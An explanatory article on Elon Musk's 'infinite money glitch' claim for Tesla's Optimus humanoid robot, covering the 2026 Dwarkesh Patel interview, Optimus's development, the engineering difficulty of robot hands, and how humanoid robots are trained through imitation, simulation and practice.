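# Elon Musk's "infinite money glitch": Optimus and the mass production of humanoid robots in the United States

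## What did Musk claim, and what is Optimus?

On 5 February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Elon Musk*, a long interview he conducted with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Collison released the same conversation on his own podcast, Cheeky Pint. About an hour in, Musk said of the human-shaped robot that his car company Tesla is developing, "I call Optimus the infinite money glitch." (Some people paraphrase this as "infinite money machine".) In video games, a money glitch is a programming error that lets a player copy currency without limit. Collison suggested that the term might fit a robot because "you can use them to make more Optimuses", and Musk agreed.

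The remark came out of a discussion of software. xAI, Musk's AI company, wants to build a program that can do anything a person can do at a computer. Musk argued that this is the most AI can achieve without a body, since it can only "move electrons" and make people more productive. He said robots would remove that limit. He also said that three things are growing exponentially: the intelligence of the software, the power of the chips that run it, and the dexterity of the robot's body. In his account, a robot's usefulness is roughly the product of the three, so if each doubled, the robot would be eight times as useful. Robots could also start making robots, so their number would grow along with their quality. Musk called the combination a "recursive multiplicative exponential", where "recursive" refers to robots making more robots.

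Because the three factors multiply, a weakness in one reduces the value of the whole robot. A robot with excellent software and rapidly improving chips is still not worth much if its hand wears out in a month. Musk gave no growth rate for any of the three.

He had used the phrase before, for a different reason. On Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025, he told analysts that "Optimus at scale is the infinite money glitch", according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The live notes on Teslarati, a Tesla news site, give his reason as a fivefold gain over a person's productivity. That claim concerns how much each robot earns, and it could hold even if people built every robot. The claim that robots will build robots is much stronger, because each new robot would then add to the capacity to build more.

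### The argument, step by step

Musk did not set out his case in order. Put together from the whole interview, it runs like this:

1. Tesla can build a robot with a hand as capable as a person's, and with enough intelligence to use that hand in ordinary surroundings.
2. Tesla can make this robot by the million in the United States.
3. The robots then take over the work of building robots, and the cost of each one falls.
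4. Labour stops being scarce, and the economy's output grows by orders of magnitude, that is, tenfold several times over.

Musk said "there are really only three hard things for humanoid robots": real-world intelligence, the hand, and manufacturing at scale. All three belong to the first half of his argument. He treated the second half, in which robots multiply and the economy grows with them, as following once the engineering is done.

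Musk said the hand is harder, from an electromechanical standpoint, than everything else in the robot combined. He said he had not seen even a demonstration robot from anyone else with a great hand, one with a human hand's full range of movement, and added, "Optimus does have that." He sounded less sure eight months later. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that on Tesla's October earnings call an Optimus engineer listed the hand among the hardest pieces of hardware still to settle, and Musk called it the main issue.

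Musk based his case for the robot's intelligence on Tesla's cars. A Tesla takes in about one and a half gigabytes of video a second and turns it into two kilobytes a second of instructions for the controls. Musk said a robot does essentially the same job with more joints. Patel objected that the extra joints make the problem harder and that Tesla has no fleet of working robots to learn from, as it does with cars. Musk accepted this as "an important limitation". He also said that none of the robot's parts can be bought ready-made, so production would grow slowly at first.

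Patel asked how the United States could build robots as cheaply and in such large numbers as China. Musk answered that China has about four times as many people and that they work harder, so "we definitely can't win with just humans". He proposed using robots to make up for the shortage of people. Patel pointed out that this was circular, because building a million robots requires the manufacturing capacity that the robots are supposed to provide. Musk replied, "You can close that recursive loop pretty quickly," and when Collison asked whether a small number of robots would be enough, he said yes.

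Another of his answers fits poorly with that one. Patel had asked what share of the human work at a Gigafactory, one of Tesla's large plants, the third version of Optimus could do. Musk said he was not sure, "Maybe it's 10-20%, maybe more", and that Tesla would go on hiring people. Robots that do a fifth of the work make a factory more productive, but people still do the rest, so human labor still limits how fast the number of robots can grow. Robots could take over the work of building more robots only if their share rose a long way, and Musk did not say how fast he expected it to rise.

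When Collison pointed out that land or copper might run short, Musk conceded that the growth would not be infinite but still claimed it would be "many, many orders of magnitude".

### Why give a robot a human shape?

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a person and is meant to work with tools and in workplaces made for people. *Elon Musk debuts humanoid Tesla robot to cheering crowd* (Krisher and O'Brien, 2022) reports that Honda unveiled its Asimo robot more than two decades before Tesla had a prototype of Optimus, and showed it pouring liquid into a cup. Among other carmakers, Hyundai bought the robot maker Boston Dynamics in 2021, and Ford worked with Agility Robotics, whose two-legged robots carry packages.

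Most factory robots are not humanoid. A typical one is a single arm bolted to the floor, and many warehouse robots run on wheels. These robots are usually cheaper and more reliable at their one job than a humanoid would be, and a wheeled base does not fall over when the power fails. But engineers have to arrange the workplace around them, whereas stairs, door handles, shelves and power drills already suit a body with two legs and two hands. Tesla said in 2022 that it gave Optimus five fingers because the robot would be working with human tools in human environments, according to IEEE Spectrum's *For Better or Worse, Tesla Bot Is Exactly What We Expected* (2022).

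The humanoid shape also matters to the economic argument. A machine that can do many jobs can sell far more units than a specialised one, and higher volume lowers the cost of each unit. If robots are to build robots, they will also have to use workstations designed for people, at least at first.

Roboticists doubted the humanoid design from the start. Tom Ryden, who directed the startup incubator Mass Robotics, told Krisher and O'Brien that a humanoid form is not necessarily the best way to make a robot affordable and useful. The robotics expert Cynthia Yeung pointed out that warehouse robots use pinchers with two or three fingers, and "there's a reason why". Evan Ackerman, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, struggled to imagine a factory job that Optimus would do better than a robot of some other shape. They are probably right about any single task. The argument for humanoids is that they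 could do the many tasks that are each too small or too changeable to justify a specialized machine, but this works only if one robot can switch between them.

An actuator is the unit that moves a robot's joint. It usually consists of an electric motor with gears or a screw, plus sensors and control electronics. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a robot or a hand can move. A joint that only bends, like a simple elbow, has one, while a shoulder has three because the arm can swing forward, lift sideways and rotate. The 2022 Optimus had 28 degrees of freedom in its body and 11 in each hand, for a total of 50.

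Makers do not always mean the same thing by "degrees of freedom." Each of those hands had 11 degrees of freedom but only six actuators. The actuators pulled the fingers closed with cables, and springs opened them again. Tesla chose this design to keep the hand simple and the number of parts low, but it gave the robot less control over its fingers because some joints could move only together with others.

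### From a dancer in a suit to version 3

Tesla announced the robot in August 2021 at AI Day, an event it held partly to recruit engineers. The company had no machine to show. *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet* (Morris, 2021) describes an actor in a robot costume who moved stiffly and then broke into a dance. Musk said the real robot would "eliminate dangerous, repetitive, and boring tasks". Tesla planned for it to be 5 feet 8 inches (173 cm) tall and weigh 125 pounds (57 kg).

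A prototype arrived about a year later, on 30 September 2022. It was heavier than first described; Inverse gives its weight as 160 pounds (73 kg). It walked across a stage in Palo Alto and waved, and Musk said it was the first time it had done so without a tether. A sleeker model with Tesla-designed actuators could not yet walk, so three men carried it onstage. The battery held 2.3 kilowatt-hours, which Tesla said was enough for about a full day of work. Over eight hours, that allows an average of less than 300 watts for the motors and computer combined.

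Wevolver's *Tesla Bot a.k.a Optimus*, an engineering site's data sheet from the early years, lists the robot's design targets: carrying 45 pounds (20 kg), lifting 150 pounds (68 kg) from the floor, holding 10 pounds (4.5 kg) at arm's length and moving at 5 miles an hour (8 km/h). The arm's-length figure is much lower because a load held far from the body has more leverage on the shoulder. The live demonstration in 2022 tested none of these targets.

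Ackerman thought Tesla's team had done an astonishing amount in about eight months but had shown nothing that other humanoids could not do. "The hard part is not building a robot," he wrote, but getting it to do something useful. Musk had made a similar complaint on stage about other companies' humanoids, which he said were "missing a brain".

The second version, slimmer and with better hands, appeared in a video in December 2023. A month later Tesla released a clip of Optimus folding a shirt, and viewers noticed a gloved human hand at the edge of the picture, making the same movements as the robot. This was teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), which draws on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes teleoperation from two other kinds of control. A pre-programmed robot follows a fixed set of instructions,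 as dancing robots often do, and an autonomous robot decides for itself what to do next. The three can look identical in a short performance.

At Tesla's "We, Robot" event in October 2024, Optimus robots walked among the guests and served drinks, and Musk predicted that Optimus would be "the biggest product ever of any kind". It later emerged that people had been helping to operate the robots, as Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) reports. The investor Gene Munster admitted that he had been "fooled" but still thought the event showed the robot's potential, according to The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). His view is reasonable with regard to the robot's body, because if a person can steer it through a crowd with a tray of drinks, its joints and motors are good enough for that task. But the event was no evidence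 of the robot's own intelligence. Doubts about that intelligence returned in December 2025, when an Optimus fell over while handing out water bottles in Miami, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*.

Tesla showed a new hand with 22 degrees of freedom in November 2024, twice as many as before, and gives the same count for version 3. In the February interview, Musk described a robot that stood 5 feet 11 inches (180 cm) tall, was at least as dexterous as a person, and could carry heavy objects for long periods without overheating. He considered version 3 good enough to build at about a million a year, but wanted a fourth version before raising production to ten million.

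The public had still not properly seen version 3 of Optimus by early October 2026, when a Tesla enthusiast found pictures of it in the company's Android app. 凤凰网's *特斯拉安卓App曝Optimus Gen 3渲染图* (2026) describes a more compact body with soft guards over the hip joints, but cautions that pictures cannot confirm what the hand can do. Early production has begun in Fremont, California, and at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December Musk predicted a useful Optimus at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026).

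### How listeners took the claim

Collison was sceptical and told Musk that self-driving cars had taken about ten years to go from compelling demonstrations to a working service, while a really advanced robot hand had not even reached the compelling demonstration. Musk answered that Tesla had already been working on it for five or six years and that much of the work on the car carries over.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was among those who responded in detail that February, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He found "infinite money glitch" an odd name for what others call the technological singularity, the point at which technology improves itself faster than people can follow. He wrote "I think I basically buy it" about Musk's account of how Tesla would build and train the robots, but he could not see why Musk should be the one to profit.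 He argued that if AI becomes as capable as Musk expects, and robots can learn by practising, Tesla's rivals can use the same AI and let their own robots practise.

He also suggested a shortcut: robots already exist and only lack control, so a program that could do anything a person does at a computer could steer one remotely, as if playing a video game. The 2024 drinks service gives this some support, because human operators ran it by remote control. But the shortcut would not solve the problem of hands that break, and assembling an actuator requires a far finer touch and more precision than passing someone a glass.

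Mowshowitz was harshest about dates: "If Elon Musk gives you a timeline on something, it means nothing." He reports that Musk describes himself as setting deadlines he expects to miss half the time. Musk's record is a little worse than that. In 2019 he promised a fleet of robotaxis by the end of 2020, and Tesla was still testing them in October 2022. The first Optimus prototype came roughly when he said it would. At its unveiling he guessed that people could buy one within three to five years, or by September 2027 at the latest. Tesla now expects its first deliveries to outside companies around the end of 2027.

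## Why is the hand so hard to build?

Musk has said that the hand is harder, electromechanically, than everything else in Optimus combined, and a rough count of motors makes this plausible. Version 3 has 25 motors for each hand, according to The Mimic (2026), a small technology site. If the rest of the body still has about 28, one for each of the joints Tesla gave it in 2022, the two hands account for nearly two thirds of the robot's motors. The hand motors also have to be some of the smallest in the robot.

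### The human hand as a machine

Most of the muscle that moves a person's fingers is in the forearm. You can feel it tighten if you hold your forearm while wiggling your fingers. Tendons run from these muscles through the wrist and along each finger, like cables. One set closes the fingers, and another, along the back of the hand, opens them. Smaller muscles in the palm spread the fingers and help steer the thumb. Because the big muscles are in the forearm, the fingers can be slim and still strong.

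Each finger has four degrees of freedom: two joints that only bend, and a knuckle that bends and also swings sideways. The thumb has about five, which makes 21 in all. Musk puts the total at 27 or 28, according to a WordSpike summary of one of his talks. Counts that high usually include the movements of the wrist.

The hand is also a sense organ. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks cites research by Roland Johansson of Umeå University in Sweden that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hand's hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle pressure and help a person feel shape and texture. Others pick up the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others detect the stretching of the skin. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about position and force. Together,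 they let a person tighten their grip on a wet glass without looking at it.

### How a robot hand works

Tesla's latest hand has much the same layout. The motors sit in the forearm and pull cables that run to the fingers, and The Mimic reports that force sensors along the cables measure the pull. Motors in the fingers would make the end of the arm heavy, and the wrist, elbow and shoulder would have to carry that weight through every movement. Each kilogram added to the hand would also reduce the load the robot can hold at arm's length by a kilogram.

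In a typical hand of this kind, a finger closes in four steps:

1. The controller sends current to a small motor, which spins fast but with little turning force, or torque.
2. Gears slow the rotation down and multiply the torque.
3. A screw or a spool converts the rotation into a straight pull on the cable.
4. The cable runs through the wrist and past the knuckle, and bends the finger.

The cable must pull much harder than the fingertip presses. If the cable passes one centimetre from the centre of the knuckle and the fingertip is eight centimetres away, the fingertip has eight times the leverage, so pressing with 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, takes a pull of 80 newtons. For a screw, the pull equals 2π times the torque times the efficiency, divided by the distance the screw advances per turn. A screw that advances 2 millimetres per turn at 80% efficiency needs about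 0.03 newton-metres of torque to pull with 80 newtons, which a small geared motor can supply. But it must turn about eight times to bend the knuckle through a right angle. A finer thread would allow a weaker motor, but the finger would close more slowly.

Heat also limits the hand's strength. A motor's torque rises in proportion to the current, but the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current, so doubling the grip force quadruples the heat. The motors heat up even when the hand is holding something still. A screw that locks under load avoids this, but a locked finger cannot give way when something knocks it, so the gear teeth absorb the impact.

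Halving a motor in every dimension cuts its torque to roughly an eighth. Designers make up the loss with more gearing, which puts heavy loads on tiny gear teeth. Cables stretch with use, rub wherever they turn a corner, and go slack or tight when the wrist bends, so the software has to keep correcting for them. Putting the motors in the palm avoids the long cables but makes the hand bulkier and usually weaker.

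The hand also has to withstand wear. A robot that picks up one part every ten seconds for 20 hours a day closes its hand more than 200,000 times a month. Suppose each of the 50 hand motors, with its gears and cable, has a 99% chance of lasting the month, and that they fail independently. The chance that all 50 last is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%, so about four robots in ten would need a hand repair every month.

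### More joints, and more to break

According to New Market Pitch's *Tesla Optimus Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), the second version of Optimus kept the 2022 hand's 11 degrees of freedom, and only the version 3 hand doubled them to 22. Tesla now uses 25 motors, enough to move every joint separately, which was not possible with the six in the 2022 hand.

The hands of Figure 02, a robot from the Californian start-up Figure, have 16 degrees of freedom. The Chinese carmaker XPeng reports 22 for the hands of its Iron robot, the same as Tesla. Boston Dynamics built a three-fingered hand with seven degrees of freedom for its Atlas robot. Tesla's number is therefore high but not unique, and alone it is weak evidence of a good hand, because it doesn't measure how hard the fingers can press, how precisely they move or how long they last.

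### Tesla's trouble with hands

Tesla planned to build 5,000 robots in 2025. By mid-year it had made a few hundred, and most of the unfinished ones lacked hands and lower forearms, according to Particle.news' *Tesla’s Optimus Robot Output Hits Only Hundreds, Missing 5,000-Unit Target* (2025). Tesla had stopped buying parts in June while new engineering leaders reworked the main components. TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Scales Back Optimus Production as Hand Design Issues Stall Assembly* (2025) describes October reports that Tesla had cut its plans for the year and temporarily halted assembly, leaving a stock of partly built robots.

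The October account comes from unnamed insiders who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet, so the many articles repeating it add little independent support. But Tesla's behaviour is consistent with it. According to Futurism's *Rock 'Em Robots*, Tesla sued a start-up that year whose co-founder had worked on Optimus, accusing the start-up of stealing trade secrets about how to produce robot hands faster. A year later, Tesla's executives publicly named the same problem.

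On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call in the summer of 2026, Musk was still promising that Optimus would have "human and then superhuman dexterity" (Tesla, 2026). In September, The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* described problems on the production lines with the hands and with automated equipment. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026), which summarises that report, describes the hands as fragile. It adds that the robots Tesla was building were not the version it plans to sell, which still has to pass stricter durability tests.

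On the October call, the engineer who named the hand as one of the hardest areas also mentioned custom gears whose reliability still worries Tesla. Lambert reports that Musk said the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear, and that a robot's skin does not heal. Tesla will therefore have to make its finger pads either very tough or cheap and quick to replace.

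Most of Optimus's electromechanical design is settling down, but the hand remains the biggest challenge, according to 易 (2026) in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. 易 also points out that a few impressive demonstrations are a long way from thousands of hours of continuous factory work. This account supports Musk's comparison, at least as a description of where Tesla's hardware engineers are stuck, but it is harder to reconcile with his claim in February that Optimus already had a great hand. Tesla may well have had a hand with the right range of movement by then, but not one that it could make reliably or that would last.

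Brooks would dispute the "everything else" part of the comparison, because he thinks legs are also unsolved. Today's humanoids balance by driving stiff legs with powerful motors, and when one falls, those legs can swing with enough energy to injure someone. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, so the danger grows quickly with size. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size robot while it walks. Humanoids walk well enough for a fenced-off area of a factory, but they need working hands even there.

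### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

A durable hand still needs something to control it. Brooks thinks training humanoids mainly on video will not make them dexterous, however much investors spend on them. He co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and later founded Rethink Robotics, which sold thousands of robots to factories.

Brooks starts from the successes of machine learning in recognising speech, labelling images and writing text. These systems all learned from enormous amounts of data. Brooks says the data was not quite raw, though the systems' makers often present it that way. Telephone engineers, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech, and speech recognition systems start from signals processed in that way. Touch has no such history. Nobody has a standard way to record what a hand feels,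 store it and play it back.

He describes two videos from Johansson's laboratory to show why this matters. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles with one once she has it, and takes about four times as long. A camera would have recorded her finger movements equally well in both cases, but in the second she lacked the touch information she used to control them.

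Brooks aimed the argument at Figure and Tesla. Figure had announced that it would teach its robots from everyday video filmed from a person's point of view. Tesla was reportedly moving away from motion-capture suits and teleoperation, and having workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts or picked things up. Brooks concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that investors were still putting billions of dollars into humanoids the following February. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and has to explain to investors why they lack legs.

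One of several good objections from Brooks's readers concerned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that she moves very differently from other people and could not do the factory jobs that humanoids are supposed to take over. He gave the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and pulling out the right object by feel.

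Another asked whether a robot could simply work slowly, since it does not need to sleep. Brooks replied that speed did not matter, because robots trained this way would not learn the tasks at all. That seems too strong, because the woman with numb fingertips in his own example did light the match. She could still feel with the rest of her hand, though, and had a lifetime of practice. A robot that worked at a quarter of a person's speed for 20 hours a day would do five hours' worth of human work, which might be enough for some jobs if the robot were cheap.

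A third reader brought up language models. Many experts once wrongly thought that a machine could not master language from text alone, without experience of the things that words refer to. Perhaps a machine could likewise learn dexterity from enough video. But the reader also noted that language models had the whole internet to learn from, and there is no comparable record of skilled hands at work. Videos of hands are plentiful, but they don't record the forces involved.

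Tesla has not answered Brooks by name, but Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, described the company's plan on the second-quarter call. He said Optimus can learn from watching factory workers and from internet video because it has a human shape. A special team adds a smaller number of high-quality demonstrations. Large numbers of robots will then practise in the Optimus Academy, Tesla's planned training facility, and learn from their own successes and failures.

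Practice answers part of the objection, because a robot that crushes a paper cup gets information about force that no video of a person holding a cup could provide. Even without sensors in its skin, the robot can estimate how hard a finger is pushing from the current in a motor or the tension in a cable. But friction in the gears and cables tends to mask the smallest forces, which are the ones that matter when something begins to slip. When a reader suggested that good sensing in the mechanism would be enough, Brooks replied that some of the sensors have to be in the skin. Elluswamy summed up Tesla's system as "pixels in, controls out", which leaves the role of touch unclear.

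Others are adding touch directly. The simplest tactile sensors measure pressure using a soft layer whose electrical resistance or ability to store charge changes when it is squeezed. A grid of them shows where the contact is. In a more elaborate kind, a tiny camera behind a soft gel films how the gel deforms, which also reveals sideways forces and slipping. Either kind makes the durability problem worse, because the sensor has to sit at the fingertip, where wear is worst, and its wires have to run back through joints that bend all day.

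A few weeks after Brooks's essay, Figure announced its next robot, Figure 03, whose fingertip sensors can detect a force of three grams, according to the company. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group built a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot's fingers follow the wearer's, and touch sensors on them record each contact. The wearer feels resistance at the joints but not the contact on the skin. The recordings pair the wearer's movements with touch data, which ordinary video lacks. Brooks called this a step forward but said it was still far from capturing everything a person feels.

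He also told a reader that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras, not to using other kinds of sensors. That claim is narrower than his title, and it is probably right. Tesla and Figure could still build dexterous robots, as long as their robots practise with hands that can sense touch.

### Would a simpler gripper do?

Engineers have long avoided these difficulties by using simpler grippers. The parallel-jaw gripper, two fingers that move together and apart, dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand. Schunk, a German company, sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are also common. Brooks writes that they work so well on parcels that soft packaging and suction grippers have evolved together. He says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong, tough and long-lasting enough for real industrial use.

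A gripper is enough when the robot only has to pick up rigid objects and put them down. That covers a lot of factory work, including loading parts into a machine, moving boxes, stacking pallets and packing identical goods. A simple gripper may need just one motor, and a worker can replace a worn rubber pad in minutes. Grippers do badly with floppy cables, power drills whose trigger has to be squeezed while the tool stays steady, and small screws that need turning around between the fingers. Engineers can design a special tool for almost any one of these jobs, but the humanoid was supposed to make that unnecessary.

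Five fingers may not add much at first. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, looked at what robots were learning from human demonstrations and guessed that they were accurate to one to three centimetres. They mostly opened and closed their hands, which is enough to fold a towel. A robot that uses its hand this way gains little from 22 degrees of freedom but still needs 25 working motors. Musk told Patel that Optimus would start with simple tasks it could do reliably, and a gripper would be enough for many of them.

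Brooks predicts that within fifteen years there will be many robots that people call humanoid, but that they will have wheels, and many will have two-fingered grippers. These robots could be profitable, but they would help much less with Musk's plan for robots to build more robots, because people would still have to thread the cables and fit the tiny gears inside each new Optimus hand.

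## How do humanoid robots learn to work, and what can they do today?

Most factory robots do not learn. An engineer programs a welding arm to follow a path, and the arm repeats it thousands of times a day. This works as long as every part arrives in the same position. Nobody could write such a program for a robot meant to do many different jobs, because it would have to cover too many objects in too many positions. Makers of humanoids instead train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to turn camera images into movements. Roboticists call this network the robot's policy.

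### From driving to handling things

Musk describes the process as "photons in, controls out". He applies this to people too, since light enters the eyes and commands go out to the muscles. By his figures, the car's network takes in 1.5 gigabytes of video a second and puts out 2 kilobytes of commands, which is 750,000 times less data. He told Patel that the video runs at 36 frames a second and the commands go out 18 times a second. The hard part is choosing what to ignore. Musk said that the leaves on a roadside tree do not matter, but it can matter a lot whether another driver is looking at you.

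A robot has to make the same kind of selection, and its commands need not be much longer. Two bytes for each of Optimus's roughly 78 motors comes to about 156 bytes. So Musk is right that the two streams of data look alike, but the length of a command is a poor measure of how hard it is to get right. A car is controlled through steering and speed, and the lanes narrow the choice further. Most of a robot's work also involves touching things, which a car has to avoid.

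The approach has had some success in cars. On Tesla's second-quarter call in July 2026, Elluswamy reported that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with no human supervisor and no notable incident. An average American drives about that far in 28 years, so the record is encouraging but not yet much evidence about rare accidents.

Patel objected that Tesla got that far by selling cars that were useful to customers long before they could drive themselves, which let the company record what good drivers do. Customers have no use for a humanoid that cannot work, so they won't take one home and generate data with it. Musk told Patel that it would be hard to duplicate the "massive training flywheel" of nearly 10 million cars. If each of those cars is on the road for an hour a day, the fleet accumulates more than 1,100 years of driving every day, of which Tesla needs to keep only the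 interesting parts.

Even a switch from one car to another takes new data. Musk said on the July call that Tesla could not put many Cybercabs, its purpose-built robotaxis, on the road until it had collected driving data specific to that car. Tesla was collecting the data with Cybercabs fitted with steering wheels and pedals. If a different car needs new data, a robot with legs and fingers will need far more. Optimus probably benefits mainly from the cars' chips, the training software and the engineers' experience, and much less from what the network has learned about driving.

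### Learning from people

The plan Elluswamy described starts with video of people at work. Trainers in Fremont recorded some of it with helmet cameras, according to a Business Insider report cited in *Musk says training Tesla's Optimus robots is like raising a toddler* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Such a video contains no motor commands, so software usually has to estimate the position of the person's joints in each frame and then work out which joint angles would put the robot in the same pose. Giving the robot a human shape makes this easier, because a pinch between thumb and forefinger has a direct equivalent on a five-fingered hand but none on a suction cup. A network can also learn more general things from video, such as how a drawer moves when someone pulls it.

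The demonstrations by Tesla's special team come next. The most direct way to record one is teleoperation, in which an operator controls the robot remotely while a computer stores each camera image with the movement the operator commanded at that moment. The network learns to predict the movement from the image, which is called imitation learning.

Robots that learn by imitation can struggle to recover from mistakes, because skilled operators rarely make them and the recordings therefore contain few examples of recovery. A small error puts the robot in a situation slightly unlike anything in its training data, which makes another error more likely. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, then at Carnegie Mellon University, showed in 2010 that the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, so in the worst case a task with ten times as many steps leads to a hundred times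 as many mistakes. Robots that only imitate therefore tend to do better at short tasks, such as picking up a cup, than at longer ones, such as clearing a table.

### Simulation and the sim-to-real gap

The robot also needs practice, which is cheapest in simulation. A simulated robot can fall over without breaking, and a data centre can run thousands of copies faster than real time. Musk said that Tesla has adapted the "physics-accurate reality generator" it built for cars to work for robots, and he spoke of running millions of simulated robots.

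But a skill learned in simulation often works less well on a physical robot, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap. A simulator calculates each movement from numbers for weight, friction, motor strength and delay, all of which are slightly wrong. Contact is especially hard to simulate, because whether a screw slips between two fingertips depends on tiny patches of surface. A policy can even rely on the simulator's mistakes, for example by learning a grip that holds only because the simulated rubber is too sticky.

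The standard remedy is to vary the simulator's physical values at random during training. A policy trained on a thousand different values for friction has a better chance of working with the real one. This method works well for walking, and it is a large part of why humanoids got better at running and dancing so quickly. It has been less successful for hands. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI described training a robot hand with about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time and easier ones 60%. Simulators have improved since, but friction and soft materials are still hard to simulate.

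Physical robots help to close the gap by showing engineers where the simulator is wrong. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Engineers send the same commands to a real robot and to its simulated copy.
2. They compare the movements and adjust the simulator's friction, delays and other settings until the two match.
3. They train the policy again in the corrected simulator.
4. They try the new policy on real robots, and its failures point to the errors that remain.

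A few robots are enough to start. A large fleet also shows how much robots of the same model differ, and how each one changes as its gears wear and its cables stretch. Musk told Patel that providing this information would be one job for the tens of thousands of robots in the Optimus Academy.

### Practice in the Optimus Academy

The Academy's robots are also there to practise. In February 2026 Musk wanted at least 10,000 of them, and perhaps as many as 30,000. On the October earnings call he put the number at 10,000 to 20,000, Stanciuc reports. Tesla said in its second-quarter report that the first robots off the production line would go to the Academy, according to Hu (2026), in *特斯拉人形机器人产线双线推进，马斯克称“量产爬坡史上最难”*. Tesla thus gets around Patel's objection that customers won't pay for robots that cannot work yet, by using the first ones itself.

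Musk calls the practice "self-play" and compares the robots to toddlers, who start off wobbly and learn by playing. The robots would have a big advantage over toddlers because they can pool their experience. When one robot finds a better way to hold a bottle, Tesla can train the shared policy on that attempt and copy the result to the others.

The term "self-play" comes from games such as Go, where a program plays millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won. Robots use a similar method, reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries a task and training makes the movements that led to success more likely and those that led to failure less likely. But no rule determines whether a robot has folded a shirt properly, so a person or a second network has to judge each attempt, and someone has to crumple the shirt again. With 10,000 robots, this would be a lot of work unless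 the robots learn to do it themselves.

There is good evidence that practice of this kind works. Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, tested it in *π\*0.6: a VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). Its robots, which were pairs of arms rather than humanoids, first learned from demonstrations, then practised while people stepped in to correct them. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of jobs the robots finished in an hour and roughly halved their failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. The experiment showed that each robot got better at the jobs it had practised, but not that 10,000 robots practising a few hundred tasks would learn to do thousands of others.

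Tesla also has to build the Academy's robots before it has settled their design. At 500 robots a week, it would need 20 weeks to make 10,000. If it then changes the hand, as its engineers expect, some of the recorded practice will come from the old design. Tesla would not have to retrain the policy from scratch, but the earliest data would be less useful.

### Models that see, read and move

Many of the most capable robots now run on a vision-language-action model. Engineers start with a network that can describe a photograph or answer a question about it because it was trained on billions of images and sentences from the internet. They then train it on robot data until it can also produce movements. The model takes in camera images, the current positions of the joints and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and it outputs a short sequence of movements, often covering about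 a second. Because the network learned what cups look like from the internet, the robot may be able to pick up a kind of cup that it never handled in training.

A large network is too slow to steer fingers directly, so many designs have two parts. The large part interprets the scene and the instruction a few times a second, and a smaller one uses the result to control movement 100 or more times a second. Musk has described a similar division of labour at a higher level, in which Grok, xAI's language model, would assign tasks to the robots, for instance if someone wanted them to build a factory.

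In *GR00T N1* (2025), Johan Bjorck and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia tested a model of this kind on a real humanoid robot, the GR-1, made by the Chinese company Fourier. The training data included video of people, 88 hours of teleoperation and a great deal of artificial data. The team used a video generator to expand the 88 hours to about 827. They also produced 780,000 simulated demonstrations, about 6,500 hours' worth, in 11 hours.

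In one test, the robot had to put objects it had never handled into a container it had never seen. It succeeded in 11 of 15 attempts. In another, it had to pick up an object with one hand, pass it to the other and place it on a shelf. It scored 11.5 out of 15, with half marks for partial success.

The researchers then gave the model extra demonstrations of particular jobs, including pouring, opening and closing things, and packing machine parts. It succeeded 77% of the time on average, compared with 46% for an older kind of policy trained only on those demonstrations. With a tenth of the demonstrations, the new model succeeded 43% of the time and the older one 10%. Broad training therefore reduced the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given success rate by about nine tenths, which matters a great deal if each one takes a person's time.

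With only 15 attempts, a robot that succeeds 11 times could have a true success rate anywhere between about 45% and 92%. Even 77% would be useless on most production lines, where mistakes on about one part in four would cost more than the robot saved. These results are also more than a year old, and robots have improved since, so the results are better evidence for the method than for what robots can do now.

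*π0.5: a Vision-Language-Action Model with Open-World Generalization* (2025), a paper from Physical Intelligence, describes a more realistic test of unfamiliar surroundings. Robots with two arms on a wheeled base learned partly from about 400 hours of recordings from around 100 homes, and then had to put away dishes and laundry in three homes they had never been in. Performance rose as the researchers added homes to the training data. With about 100, the robots did roughly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home. So robots can learn to do a familiar chore in an unfamiliar place, but Musk has promised robots that can do unfamiliar chores, which is harder.

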